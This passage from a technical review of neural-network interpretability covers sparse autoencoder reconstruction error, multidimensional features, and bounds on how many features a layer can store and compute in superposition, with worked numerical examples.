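The other figures are not comparable with each other either. The two entries for loss use different scales, and one could convert between them only by knowing how each model's loss depends on its training compute. Percentages of variance depend on how researchers treat very long vectors. Gao and colleagues scale every vector to length one before measuring the error, while a measurement on raw vectors gives the long ones more weight. Suppose that the first of 64 tokens has a vector ten times as long as the others, and that an SAE rebuilds it perfectly but misses 30% of the squared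 length of every other vector. On scaled vectors the error is still about 30%. On raw vectors it is

63 × 0.3/(63 + 100) ≈ 12%.

McDougall and colleagues exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text from their measurements, and *Qwen-Scope* removes extremely long vectors from the training data.

Reconstruction quality also depends on where in the model the SAE is applied and on how far into the text a token appears. In Gemma 3, SAEs on the residual stream increased the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of MLP or attention layers, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same. This is expected, because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written, while an MLP's output is a single addition to it. We therefore can't infer from Bricken and colleagues' results for one MLP how well a dictionary would fit a residual stream. Tokens late in a text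 are also harder to reconstruct than early ones, which affects comparisons between Gao and colleagues, who used texts of 64 tokens, and McDougall and colleagues, who tested on texts of 1,024.

Comparisons within one set of dictionaries are safer. In Gemma 3, increasing n or k improved the fit but had little effect on how well descriptions predicted the latents.

### The predictable part of the error

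Researchers sometimes use "dark matter" for the part of an activation that an SAE leaves out. If this part were only noise, it would be unpredictable from the activation vector. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues tested this with open dictionaries, mainly for Gemma 2, by fitting a linear map from h to the error h − ĥ and evaluating it on new activations. The map's R², averaged over the coordinates, was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

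A missing direction would produce this kind of error. Suppose that

h = s + gu,

where s is a sum of dictionary directions, u is a direction that the dictionary lacks, and g is its strength. If the SAE rebuilds s correctly, the error is gu. A linear readout along u recovers g, apart from interference, and so predicts the error. This works whether g is nonzero on every token or on one token in a thousand. A predictable error is therefore compatible with the sparse model, since a dictionary that is too small would leave one. Consistent with this explanation, the predictable part shrank as n grew.

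The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as n grew, so larger dictionaries of the same type may not remove it. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained variance with

0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317.

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million, with a limit of 19%. As with GPT-4, the limit is an extrapolation. Both parts of the error increased the model's loss in proportion to their size.

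Adding the predicted error to an SAE's output would not repair the SAE, because the prediction uses all of h and the result would no longer be a sum of a few directions. Engels and colleagues suggest modeling an activation vector as a sparse sum plus a dense component. The error then consists of features the dictionary has not learned, the dense component, and mistakes the SAE introduces. The SAE does introduce mistakes, since Gao and colleagues noticeably reduced the error by keeping the same active latents and readjusting only their strengths.

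### Circles and curves

The dictionary model gives every feature one direction, but some features occupy more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues cite another paper by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week, the months and the years on circles, each in a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs can hide such a circle because they can easily reconstruct its points with separate latents. For example, seven latents, one for each day, can reconstruct seven points on a circle exactly with only one latent active at a time.

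Even a circle on which every angle occurs is easy to approximate. Let a dictionary have m evenly spaced directions in the plane of the circle, with only one latent active at a time. If all angles are equally likely, the average unexplained share is

1/2 − (m/4π) sin(2π/m),

which is 18% for 4 latents, 6.4% for 7 and 2.3% for 12. If two latents can be active, the error disappears completely for any m of at least 3, because the two directions on either side of a point always combine to give it. A low reconstruction error therefore cannot show whether a feature has one dimension or two. The difference matters for understanding the computation. If a later layer added three days by rotating the circle, a list of seven separate latents would make this look like seven unrelated rules.

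Circles contradict the assumption of one direction per feature, but they fit a sparse model in which features can have several dimensions. We can write it as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + error,

where fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, Vᵢ holds one direction for each of them, and only a few of the lists are nonzero on any input. For the days of the week, the list would have two numbers, the coordinates of a point on the circle.

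Some families of activations curve through more than two dimensions. Shi and colleagues mention a language model that represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along such a curve. An SAE can cover the curve with many latents, each covering a short stretch. If only one latent is active at a time, doubling the number of latents reduces the error to about a quarter, as it does for the circle. A curved surface has two free parameters, so the same improvement takes four times as many latents. With r parameters, it takes 2^r times as many. Bhalla and colleagues found that five SAE designs used far more latents for curved families than the number of dimensions the families occupy.

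When a family of latents lies along a curve, the approximation can still be sparse, because only one or two latents per family need to be active. But n is then no longer the number of features. A hundred latents for positions in a line may all describe one quantity, and a larger dictionary would describe it more finely. A model with few active families, each contributing a point on its own curve, would describe such activations better.

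### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some features are active on many tokens. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found the same few dense latents in dictionaries trained in different ways. One was nonzero on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text. Another was nonzero on about 35% and was more active towards the beginning. These two might be active on even more tokens if TopK did not cut off their weaker values. A latent for the first position was nonzero on about 30% of tokens, mostly with weak values at other positions that seemed meaningless, and a latent for repetitive text was nonzero on about 20%. Each of these last two often came with a latent pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, which Gao and colleagues suspect is a failure of training.

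A few dense latents are a small problem for the sparse model, because these four together add only about 1.25 to the average number of active latents. They are also consistent with the toy models, in which features that were always active had their own perpendicular directions. The natural modification is to add a small dense part to the sparse sum, with a fixed set of directions for quantities that every token has, such as position.

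McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent activity so strongly that no latent in their residual-stream SAEs was active on more than 10% of tokens. They had reason to discourage dense latents, since descriptions of frequent latents were slightly less accurate. But the penalty does not change the language model's activations, so if they contain a dense quantity, the SAE must either spread it over several rarer latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

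A dense part with many dimensions would be a more serious problem. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many dense latents, and the solutions resembled principal components more than a sparse code. Removing a single latent also had less concentrated effects. The dense component that Engels and colleagues propose would not fit into any low-dimensional subspace. If it exists, a purely sparse model is wrong about that part of the activations, and adding a few dense latents will not correct it. The experiments so far do not distinguish such a component from features the dictionaries failed to learn, so it is only a possible explanation of the error.

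## How many features a layer can store and read back

With no limit on the readout, a layer could store as many features as we like. Suppose n features are each on (1) or off (0), and a layer with a single dimension gives feature i the direction 1/2ⁱ. The activation is then

h = f₁/2 + f₂/4 + f₃/8 + …,

and its binary digits list the features. This follows the dictionary model with no error, for any n. But a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot pick out the fifth digit of a number, and with 50 features an error of 10⁻¹⁵ in h would corrupt the last one. A useful measure of capacity therefore has to specify the readout, the combinations of features the layer must handle, and the acceptable error. As Shi and colleagues point out, bounds that seem to conflict often differ in one of these choices.

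### The smallest possible interference

A linear readout can use a direction vᵢ for feature i that differs from wᵢ, the direction along which the layer stores it. It returns

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · error.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. We require vᵢ · wᵢ = 1 because otherwise we could make the interference arbitrarily small by shrinking vᵢ, which would shrink the signal by the same factor.

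*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof that some interference must remain. Let M be the n × n matrix with entries vᵢ · wⱼ.

1. The diagonal entries of M are all 1, so they add up to n.
2. M is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so its rank is at most d.
3. For any matrix of rank at most d, the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries of M therefore add up to at least n²/d.
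4. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) other entries.

The average squared overlap is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest overlap satisfies

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

If the directions have length one and each feature's readout uses its own direction, this is the Welch bound on the largest overlap among n directions. The bound is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. The proof allows any readout directions vᵢ, so no choice of them can get below the bound.

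Take a layer with d = 4,096 and n = 65,536, or 16 features per dimension. The bound is then about 0.015. Suppose that every pair of directions has an overlap of exactly this size and that k = 50 features are active with strength 1. Each active feature receives interference from 49 others:

random signs: √49 × 0.015 ≈ 0.11

all the same sign: 49 × 0.015 ≈ 0.74.

Typically, the readout for an active feature is about 0.9 or 1.1 instead of 1, which is easy to tell from 0. In the worst case, the readout is 0.26 for an active feature on one input and 0.76 for an inactive feature on another, so no single threshold classifies both correctly.

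These numbers are slightly idealised. A classical result used by Ivanitskiy and colleagues implies that, at this ratio of features to dimensions, all overlaps can equal the Welch bound only if 1/overlap is an odd integer, and here it is 66.1. Random directions do just as well in the typical case, with overlaps of about 1/64, or 0.016. Their worst case is much worse, since the largest overlap among the two billion pairs is about 0.1. If the 50 features that overlap most with a given inactive feature were all active, they would together push its reading to about 2.7.

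A low average overlap does not guarantee recovery. Borobia and colleagues describe a dictionary that repeats d perpendicular directions several times. Its average squared overlap equals the bound, but no readout can distinguish the copies.

### Small errors and a poor score

A linear readout can have small errors and still explain little of a feature's variance. Shi and colleagues show that if n features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every linear readout leaves at least (n − d)/n of the total variance unexplained, so its average R² is at most d/n. This limit is 1/2 for two features in one dimension, the value found earlier, and 1/16 in the larger example.

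The score is so low because the features are rare. A feature active on 50 of every 65,536 inputs has a variance of about 0.0008, while the interference has a variance of about 0.012. But the typical interference is only 0.11 and an active feature has a strength of 1, so a readout that outputs 1 when the reading exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise, removes nearly all of the error. With random directions and random sets of 50 active features, this readout should classify all 65,536 features correctly on about 82% of inputs, and its R² is above 0.99.

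### One linear readout for every input

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study a stronger guarantee: one linear readout must recover every feature's strength to within ε, for any input with at most k nonzero strengths, each between −1 and 1. The dictionary and the readout can be designed together. For n features, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

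The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features cause an interference of at most k · ε/k = ε. For fixed k and ε, the number of random directions that satisfy this overlap limit grows exponentially with the layer's dimension d, so a layer can store exponentially many linearly readable features.

The exponential growth helps only when n is large. For k = 50 and ε = 1/2, every overlap must stay below 0.01, and the proof then requires about 444,000 dimensions for 65,536 features. Perpendicular directions would require only 65,536 dimensions. With these values of k and ε, the construction uses fewer dimensions than perpendicular directions only above roughly 530,000 features.

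The lower bound rules out a better arrangement for large n. Its proof has three steps:

1. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, any group of n/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain two that interfere by more than ε/k.
2. A theorem about graphs without large cliques turns this into a count of interfering pairs. There are so many that some readout picks up at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each.
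3. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. An input on which exactly those k features are active pushes the readout off by more than ε.

The theorem assumes that n is greater than 5k³/ε², which is 2.5 million for k = 50 and ε = 1/2, so it does not cover the case of 65,536 features. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in k of order log n, where the condition is easy to meet.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not improve the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are on or off, when the output only has to be positive for exactly the active ones. An offset and an increasing function preserve the order of the linear readings, so if they separate active from inactive cases, a threshold on the linear reading would too. In the example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU readout likewise failed when both were active.

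The bounds concern overlaps between readout directions and feature directions, and the angles between the features themselves can be very different. In a construction by Garg and colleagues, the vectors c₁, …, cₙ, a and b all have length one and are almost perpendicular. Let

wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a, vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b.

Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each readout has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature. The readout still works, because vᵢ · wᵢ is close to 1 and vᵢ · wⱼ is close to 0. A high cosine between two dictionary directions therefore does not show that a network confuses the features. However, such arrangements need long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths near one and ε is small, each readout must point almost along its feature, and different features must be almost perpendicular.

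### Sparse optimisation

Compressed sensing reads all the features together by finding the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among those that reproduce h exactly. With a suitable dictionary, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero strengths, however large or small those strengths are. For k = 50 and n = 65,536, k log(n/k) is about 360, so the required width would be below 4,096 even with a constant factor of ten.

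A dictionary is suitable if it nearly preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero strengths, a condition called restricted isometry. Two different lists with k nonzero strengths each then cannot produce the same h, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero strengths and so cannot map to zero. A random dictionary meets the condition with high probability if the layer is wide enough.

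Small pairwise overlaps between features give a weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues note that a proof that relies on kμ being small, where k is the number of active features and μ is the largest overlap, works only for k up to about √d, because the Welch bound keeps μ from falling much below 1/√d in a layer with d dimensions.

The joint search does better than separate readings because it accounts for what each active feature contributes to the others' readings. For example, iterative hard thresholding, another sparse-recovery method, reads every feature linearly, keeps the k largest estimates, subtracts their combined contribution from h, and uses the remainder to correct the estimates. As the estimates improve, less interference is left. The correction that worked for three directions in a plane was also a sparse optimisation, since it gave the nonnegative strengths with the smallest total.

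Compressed sensing also assumes the dictionary is known, so it doesn't establish whether fitted directions are the true ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives one condition for uniqueness. If the data contain every combination of features, an exact dictionary with fewer directions than the true one must use at least twice as many directions on some input.

### All patterns or almost all

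Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each entry of x marks a feature as on or off. They count a readout as successful if its output is positive for exactly the active features. This is easier than recovering how strongly each feature is active, but the difficulty still depends heavily on whether the readout must succeed on every pattern of active features.

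An exact test determines whether a threshold can separate active from inactive features in every pattern with at most k active features. An inactive feature can receive up to k positive contributions, while an active one can receive up to k − 1 negative ones. The threshold exists if, for every feature, the sum of the k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones is less than the squared length of the feature's direction. If all overlaps have size μ, both signs are common and the directions have length one, this condition becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1. The largest k is then of order √d, and would be 33 for an overlap of 0.015. For random directions, the guaranteed k is lower by a factor of order √(log n).

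If each feature is on independently with probability k/n, the readout succeeds with high probability for k up to order d/log n, provided the directions are evenly spread and their overlaps are well below 1/log n. The gap between this limit and the worst-case limit comes from cancellation, as with the values 0.11 and 0.74 in the worked example. In random patterns, contributions partly cancel and the interference grows as √(k/d). It must be small enough that none of the n features is likely to cross the threshold, which introduces the factor of log n. In the worst pattern nothing cancels, so the interference grows as k/√d and reaches order 1 when k is about √d.

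At d = 4,096 and n = 65,536, the constants in the theorem for random patterns are too conservative for it to be useful. If the overlaps were at the Welch bound, the theorem would guarantee success with 99% probability for only about 21 active features on average, fewer than the 33 guaranteed for every pattern. The orders of growth suggest a large difference in the other direction, since √d is 64 and d/log n is about 370, but they leave out the constants. With a million dimensions and again 16 features per dimension, the theorem would guarantee about 5,500 active features on average, compared with 516 for every pattern.

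Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a similar result for a purely linear readout. For a fixed set of k active features with strengths between −1 and 1, and a random dictionary, every reading is within ε of the correct strength with probability at least 1 − δ if there is no noise and

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With k = 50, n = 65,536, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 6,600 dimensions, compared with 444,000 for the construction that works for every input. At 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers up to 31 active features. Vompa's simulations, with 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials per setting, closely matched a normal approximation when failures were rare. That approximation usually gives lower failure rates than the proven bound, so the bound is conservative here too.

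The probability in this theorem comes from drawing the dictionary at random, while a trained network has one dictionary and many inputs. The result still applies to inputs that are independent of the dictionary. If each active set fails for at most 1% of dictionaries, then at most 10% of dictionaries can fail on more than 10% of inputs. Training fits the dictionary to the data, which breaks this independence and may reduce or increase interference between features that often occur together.

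| Readout | Inputs covered | Success | Width d | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every input (Garg and colleagues) | at most k nonzero strengths in [−1, 1] | every strength within ε | order k² log n is enough; order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary | dictionary and readout designed together; n > 5k³/ε² for the lower bound |
| Linear, most dictionaries (Vompa) | any fixed set of k active features, strengths in [−1, 1] | every strength within ε, with high probability | order k log n is enough | random dictionary, independent of the strengths; little noise |
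| Sparse optimisation | at most k nonzero strengths of any size | exact recovery | order k log(n/k) is enough | known dictionary with restricted isometry; no noise |
| ReLU, all patterns (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | at most k features on, the rest off | positive output for exactly the active features | order k² | equal overlaps at the Welch bound; random directions add a factor of log n to the guaranteed width |
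| ReLU, random patterns (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | each feature on independently with probability k/n | the same, with high probability | well above k log n is enough | evenly spread directions; overlaps well below 1/log n |

### Dictionaries from trained models

Borobia and colleagues give an exact test for a single feature i in a given dictionary. The test uses all the ways to write wᵢ as a weighted sum of the other directions, with weights between −1 and 1. For each one, P is the sum of the positive weights and N is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The quantity κᵢ is the smallest possible value of the larger of P and 1 + N. Some linear readout with a threshold reads feature i correctly on every pattern of up to k active features if and only if κᵢ > k.

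For two opposite directions, w₁ = −w₂, so P = 0, N = 1 and κ₁ = 2. The readout works with one active feature and fails with two. For the three directions in a plane, w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, so κ₁ = 3 and the readout works with up to two active features.

For large dictionaries, they used a condition that guarantees failure and takes less computation to check. They applied it to 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 matrices through which MLP neurons write their output. Each had some pattern of active features that was certain to make at least one direction unreadable, and the number of active features needed ranged from 13 to 45. Random dictionaries of the same shape reached that point with 4 to 40 more active features. SAEs commonly use 50 or more latents per token, so these worst cases lie within their normal range of activity. But such patterns may be extremely rare in text, and the latents may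 not be the features that the network reads.

For SAE dictionaries, the average squared interference under the best linear readout was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random dictionaries. To test whether SAE training alone causes this, Borobia and colleagues compared published SAEs for a small language model with SAEs trained the same way on a randomised copy of the model. The SAEs for the randomised copy were only 0.4% to 0.7% above the minimum, and were lower than those for the original model in all ten layers. In this one pair of models, the uneven use of the space therefore reflects what the language model learned.

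### What the next layer can reach

A neuron in an MLP layer applies one linear map and one nonlinearity to its input, so a neuron that has to detect a single feature has the same limits as a linear readout with a threshold. If 200 of the 65,536 features are active in 4,096 dimensions, with random directions and strengths of 1, the typical interference is 0.22. A threshold of about 0.75 works best, but it still misses about 26 of the 200 active features and wrongly detects about 23 inactive ones. Sparse optimisation needs a width of about 1,160 times a constant, so it could recover all 200 exactly if that constant is below about 3.5. The layer would then contain information that the next layer cannot extract without errors in one step.

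A dictionary method that solves this optimisation well could therefore find features that the network doesn't use, which is why Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger sparse-coding algorithms. An ordinary SAE is less likely to find such features, because its encoder also applies one linear map and a simple nonlinearity.

An SAE could also miss features. Vompa concludes that language models could store features too densely for a standard SAE to read, because transformers have many layers and, according to a proof Vompa cites, can carry out iterative sparse recovery. The proof shows that such a transformer can be built, but not that training produces one. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer readout would gain.

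A layer may also use a feature without recovering its strength accurately, since errors in many weak readings can cancel in a later sum. A feature that is easy to read may still have no neuron that reads it. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can make only as many linear readings as it has neurons. With four neurons per input dimension, the next layer in the example would have 16,384 neurons, a quarter of the number of features, so it could not give each feature its own neuron. The number of neurons may therefore limit what the network can compute from the stored features, even when there is ample room to store them.

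## How many functions can be computed on features in superposition

Storing one more feature takes few of a layer's resources, because almost any random direction works. To compute a new feature, the network also needs weights that encode which stored features it depends on. And because a nonlinear function acts on one neuron at a time, a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons must use some neurons for several functions, so those neurons also respond to unrelated features. Computing a feature therefore takes more resources than storing one, and how much more depends on whether we count neurons, parameters or the dimensions of the stored vector.

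The standard test case is the AND of two features that are each on (1) or off (0). A single neuron computes it exactly, since ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can then produce other functions of the same two features:

f₁ OR f₂ = f₁ + f₂ − (f₁ AND f₂)

f₁ XOR f₂ = f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂).

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n features. For n = 65,536, that is about 2.1 billion pairs, so no real layer has enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

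### Shared neurons for every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, ask how few neurons are enough for all pairs when at most k features are on. They count an AND as computed if some linear readout of the neurons returns its value to within ε on every allowed input. Here d is the number of neurons in the layer that does the computing. Their construction has three parts:

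1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Each input joins the subset with probability p and has weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1. Its value is then one less than the number of active inputs in its subset, or zero if none are active.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the neurons whose subsets contain both.

For example, ten inputs form 45 pairs. One can choose 30 groups of four inputs so that any three inputs appear together in exactly one group, and any two then appear together in four groups. If each group gets a neuron, 30 neurons cover all 45 pairs. With a suitable numbering, the four groups that contain both input 1 and input 2 are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 9, 10}.

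| Active inputs | Values of the four neurons | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5/4 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

When inputs 1 and 3 are on, the first neuron is active even though input 2 is off. This adds an error of only 1/4 to the reading for inputs 1 and 2, because the reading averages four neurons. Each further active input can add another 1/4. With up to four active inputs, the reading for a pair that is not fully on stays below 1, but with five it can reach 1. Without the neurons, the linear reading (f₁ + f₂)/2 would be wrong by 1/2 whenever exactly one of the two inputs was on.

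With random subsets, about dp² neurons contain a given pair of inputs, and a fraction p of those, or about dp³, also contain a given third input. If one input of the pair is on, the k − 1 other active inputs add a false reading of about (k − 1)p. A smaller p reduces this error but leaves fewer neurons for each pair. Hänni and colleagues choose p = (log n)²/√d, so the error falls as 1/√d while every pair still has about (log n)⁴ neurons. If k and ε are fixed and each input has its own neuron, the required width grows only as a power of log n.

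If the inputs are already in superposition, each neuron has to read its subset from overlapping directions, which causes interference. Hänni and colleagues give a width of about √n for this case, up to powers of log n, although their abstract gives the larger figure n^(2/3). A rough estimate supports the larger figure for this construction. A neuron reads about pn features with an error of about √(k/d) each, and with random signs these errors add up to about √(pnk/d). For every pair to share a neuron, p can't be much smaller than 1/√d, so the total error is small only when d is well above n^(2/3). But for layers with dense random weights, one of their corollaries allows n to be any fixed power of d.

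### What the formulas give at present widths

These results describe what happens as n grows with k fixed, and they leave out constants and powers of log n, factors that are very large at realistic sizes. The proof for separate inputs uses a width of order (log n)⁸/ε². With a constant of one, n = 65,536 and ε = 1/4, that is 3.7 billion neurons, more than one for every pair of inputs. With the same constant and ε, the width is smaller than the number of inputs only when there are more than about ten trillion inputs. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the formula for the probability p gives 1.9, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

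The proof's bounds are loose, so we can try a smaller version in which each pair has about 100 neurons and the false reading (k − 1)p stays below 1/4. With 50 active features, p must be about 1/200 and the layer needs about 3.8 million neurons, far fewer than 2.1 billion but far more than the 16,384 in the layer considered earlier. That layer would be large enough for at most four active features, and each of its neurons would read about 5,000 of the 65,536 inputs and so take part in about 13 million pairs.

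### Dense circuits

A layer with random dense weights also makes every AND readable. Suppose each neuron has a weight of +1 or −1 for each of two inputs and no bias. If both inputs are on, neurons with weights (+1, +1) output 2 and the other three kinds output 0, so neurons whose two weights have the same sign average 1 and those with opposite signs average 0. If only one input is on, both groups average 1/2. The difference between the two averages therefore equals the AND.

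Hänni and colleagues prove that this works with normally distributed weights. Other active inputs add noise to the reading, but the noise shrinks as 1/√d. A linear probe may therefore find the AND of two features in a layer even if the network did not learn to compute it and no later layer uses it.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a similar dense circuit in a network trained with 100 separate inputs, 1,000 neurons and a separate output for every pair of inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Each neuron used only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. The table gives their values when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

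| Weights for the two inputs | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Other weighted sums of the same four classes give any other function of the two inputs. For each pair of inputs, every neuron belongs to one of the four classes, so every neuron contributes to every output.

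Dense wiring exposes each neuron to more interference, but it also gives each readout more neurons to average over. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d (log n)²) for the sparse construction, so the dense circuit is better when k is well below √d/(log n)². This estimate relies on several unproved approximations and omits constants that could change which circuit is better at the size of the experiment. With the experiment's 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, √d/(log n)² is about 1.5, and the experiment used k = 3. At that size, the formula for the sparse construction gives p = 0.67, which is not sparse.

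### Removing errors between layers

In a network with several layers, errors in one layer's readings enter the next and can grow at every step. Hänni and colleagues propose to put a correction layer between successive computing layers. It works as follows:

1. Assign each feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons and a random sign for each neuron in the set.
2. Read every feature linearly from the activation vector. Add each reading, with the assigned signs, to that feature's neurons.
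3. Round the value of each neuron to the nearest integer between −2 and 2.
4. Read each feature again by averaging over its neurons, after undoing the signs.

ReLUs can do the rounding. Between 0 and 1, for example, the function is

3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3),

which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1. Any error smaller than 1/3 disappears completely. The remaining error comes from active features whose sets of neurons overlap, and is of order √(k/d), up to a factor of log d.

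Rounding works only if the errors arriving at a neuron add up to less than 1/3. With d = 4,096, n = 65,536 and k = 50, each neuron receives readings of about 145 features. The typical error of a reading is 0.11, so the total error is typically √145 × 0.11 ≈ 1.3, and most neurons would round to the wrong integer. As d grows with k fixed, the condition holds if n stays below roughly d^1.5.

Hänni and colleagues claim that a network can imitate a deep Boolean circuit by alternating the two kinds of layer. If the circuit has L layers of n gates, each combining at most two inputs, the network has 2L layers of width about k²n^(2/3), up to powers of log n. The network gives the right answer on nearly all inputs for which no layer of the circuit has more than k active gates. This result is less secure than the single-layer ones because the proof is a sketch of a few sentences that does not track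 errors through the whole network, and parts of the appendix are still in note form. All the results assume on/off features, so they do not cover features with graded strengths.

An experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel, cited by Hänni and colleagues, gives weak evidence that GPT-2 corrects errors. Small changes to the model's activation vectors hardly affected its output, as one would expect if later layers removed small errors.

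### Counting parameters

The constructions for all pairs leave the readouts out of the cost. A real layer has to write particular results in the directions where the next layer looks for them, and its weights have to specify which result goes where. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use this to prove a lower bound. They consider a network whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of q ANDs. The argument is short:

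1. Choose q pairs of inputs. There are q! ways to assign them to the q outputs, and each gives a different function.
2. If the network's parameters take up B bits in total, they have at most 2ᴮ settings, and each setting computes one function.
3. Therefore 2ᴮ ≥ q!, which means B ≥ log₂(q!) ≈ q log₂ q − 1.44q.

A fixed number of d × d weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight can store on the order of d² bits. Computing q arbitrary ANDs therefore requires a width of at least order √(q log q), or equivalently, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d arbitrary ANDs. This argument doesn't depend on ReLUs or superposition, so the limit holds for any activation function.

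For example, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 8 bits per weight holds about 134 million bits. For any number of ANDs above about 6.3 million, there are ordered lists that this matrix cannot compute, whatever its weights. By Vompa's bound, described earlier, about 340 random dimensions are enough to store 6.3 million features when two are active and each reading may be off by 1/2. For a fixed number of active features, the width needed to store q features grows as log q, while the width needed to compute q arbitrary ANDs grows slightly faster than √q. Shi and colleagues note that this separation applies to particular families of Boolean tasks and to networks of fixed depth.

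The bound still holds, with a smaller constant, if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below one half. To prove this, Adler and Shavit test the network only on q inputs, each of which turns on exactly one of the ANDs. If they tested it on all inputs with two active features, a network that always outputs zero could be right almost every time when q is small compared with the number of feature pairs. They then choose a large set of orderings that differ from each other on many of the q test inputs, so the ordering a network was meant to compute can be identified even if some of its outputs are wrong.

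If the order of the outputs does not matter, the network only has to specify which pairs it computes. For a network without errors, this takes at least

q log₂(n(n − 1)/(2q))

bits. It is still of order q log n when q is much smaller than the number of pairs, but falls to order q when q is a fixed fraction of them. When q includes every pair, there is only one possible set, and nothing is left to specify.

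### A nearly matching construction

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the lower bound. It computes any q ANDs without error, using a width of order √q log q and a fixed number of layers, as long as at most two inputs are on. The simplest version is for inputs that appear in few of the ANDs:

1. Recover approximate values of the n inputs from the d-dimensional activation vector.
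2. Assign each AND a random set of neurons, called its output channel, and send both of its inputs there.
3. Subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, so that most of the channel's neurons are active only if both inputs are on.
4. Average over the channel to read the AND, write the result into a new d-dimensional vector, and remove the remaining noise with thresholds.

The lists of n inputs and q outputs appear only in the design, and the finished network has only narrow layers. Steps 1 and 2 are linear, so we can multiply their matrices in advance to get a single d × d matrix. We can combine the averaging and writing in step 4 in the same way. We can still describe what the network does as a sparse computation with q neurons.

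An input that appears in many ANDs would cause too much interference in output channels. For pairs of such inputs, Adler and Shavit use a version of Hänni and colleagues' approach, which assigns each input a random set of neurons and computes the AND of two inputs on the neurons their sets share. They handle pairs with only one such input separately.

The construction again scales poorly with the number of active features. For k active inputs, the required width grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log n. With 50 active features, 2ᵏ alone is about 10¹⁵. The construction establishes how the required width grows with q when very few features are active, but it isn't a realistic design for a language model's layer.

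### Why all pairs can need fewer neurons

Computing the AND of every pair of n inputs makes q about n²/2, so Adler and Shavit's lower bound on width would be at least of order n. Yet the construction by Hänni and colleagues needs a width of only a power of log n. The two results do not conflict, because Hänni and colleagues give each AND its own readout, and these readouts form a d × q matrix outside the d neurons. That matrix can hold the q log q bits of the lower bound even when d is only of order log q. Adler and Shavit's bound counts only d × d matrices, so the outputs must also fit into d dimensions.

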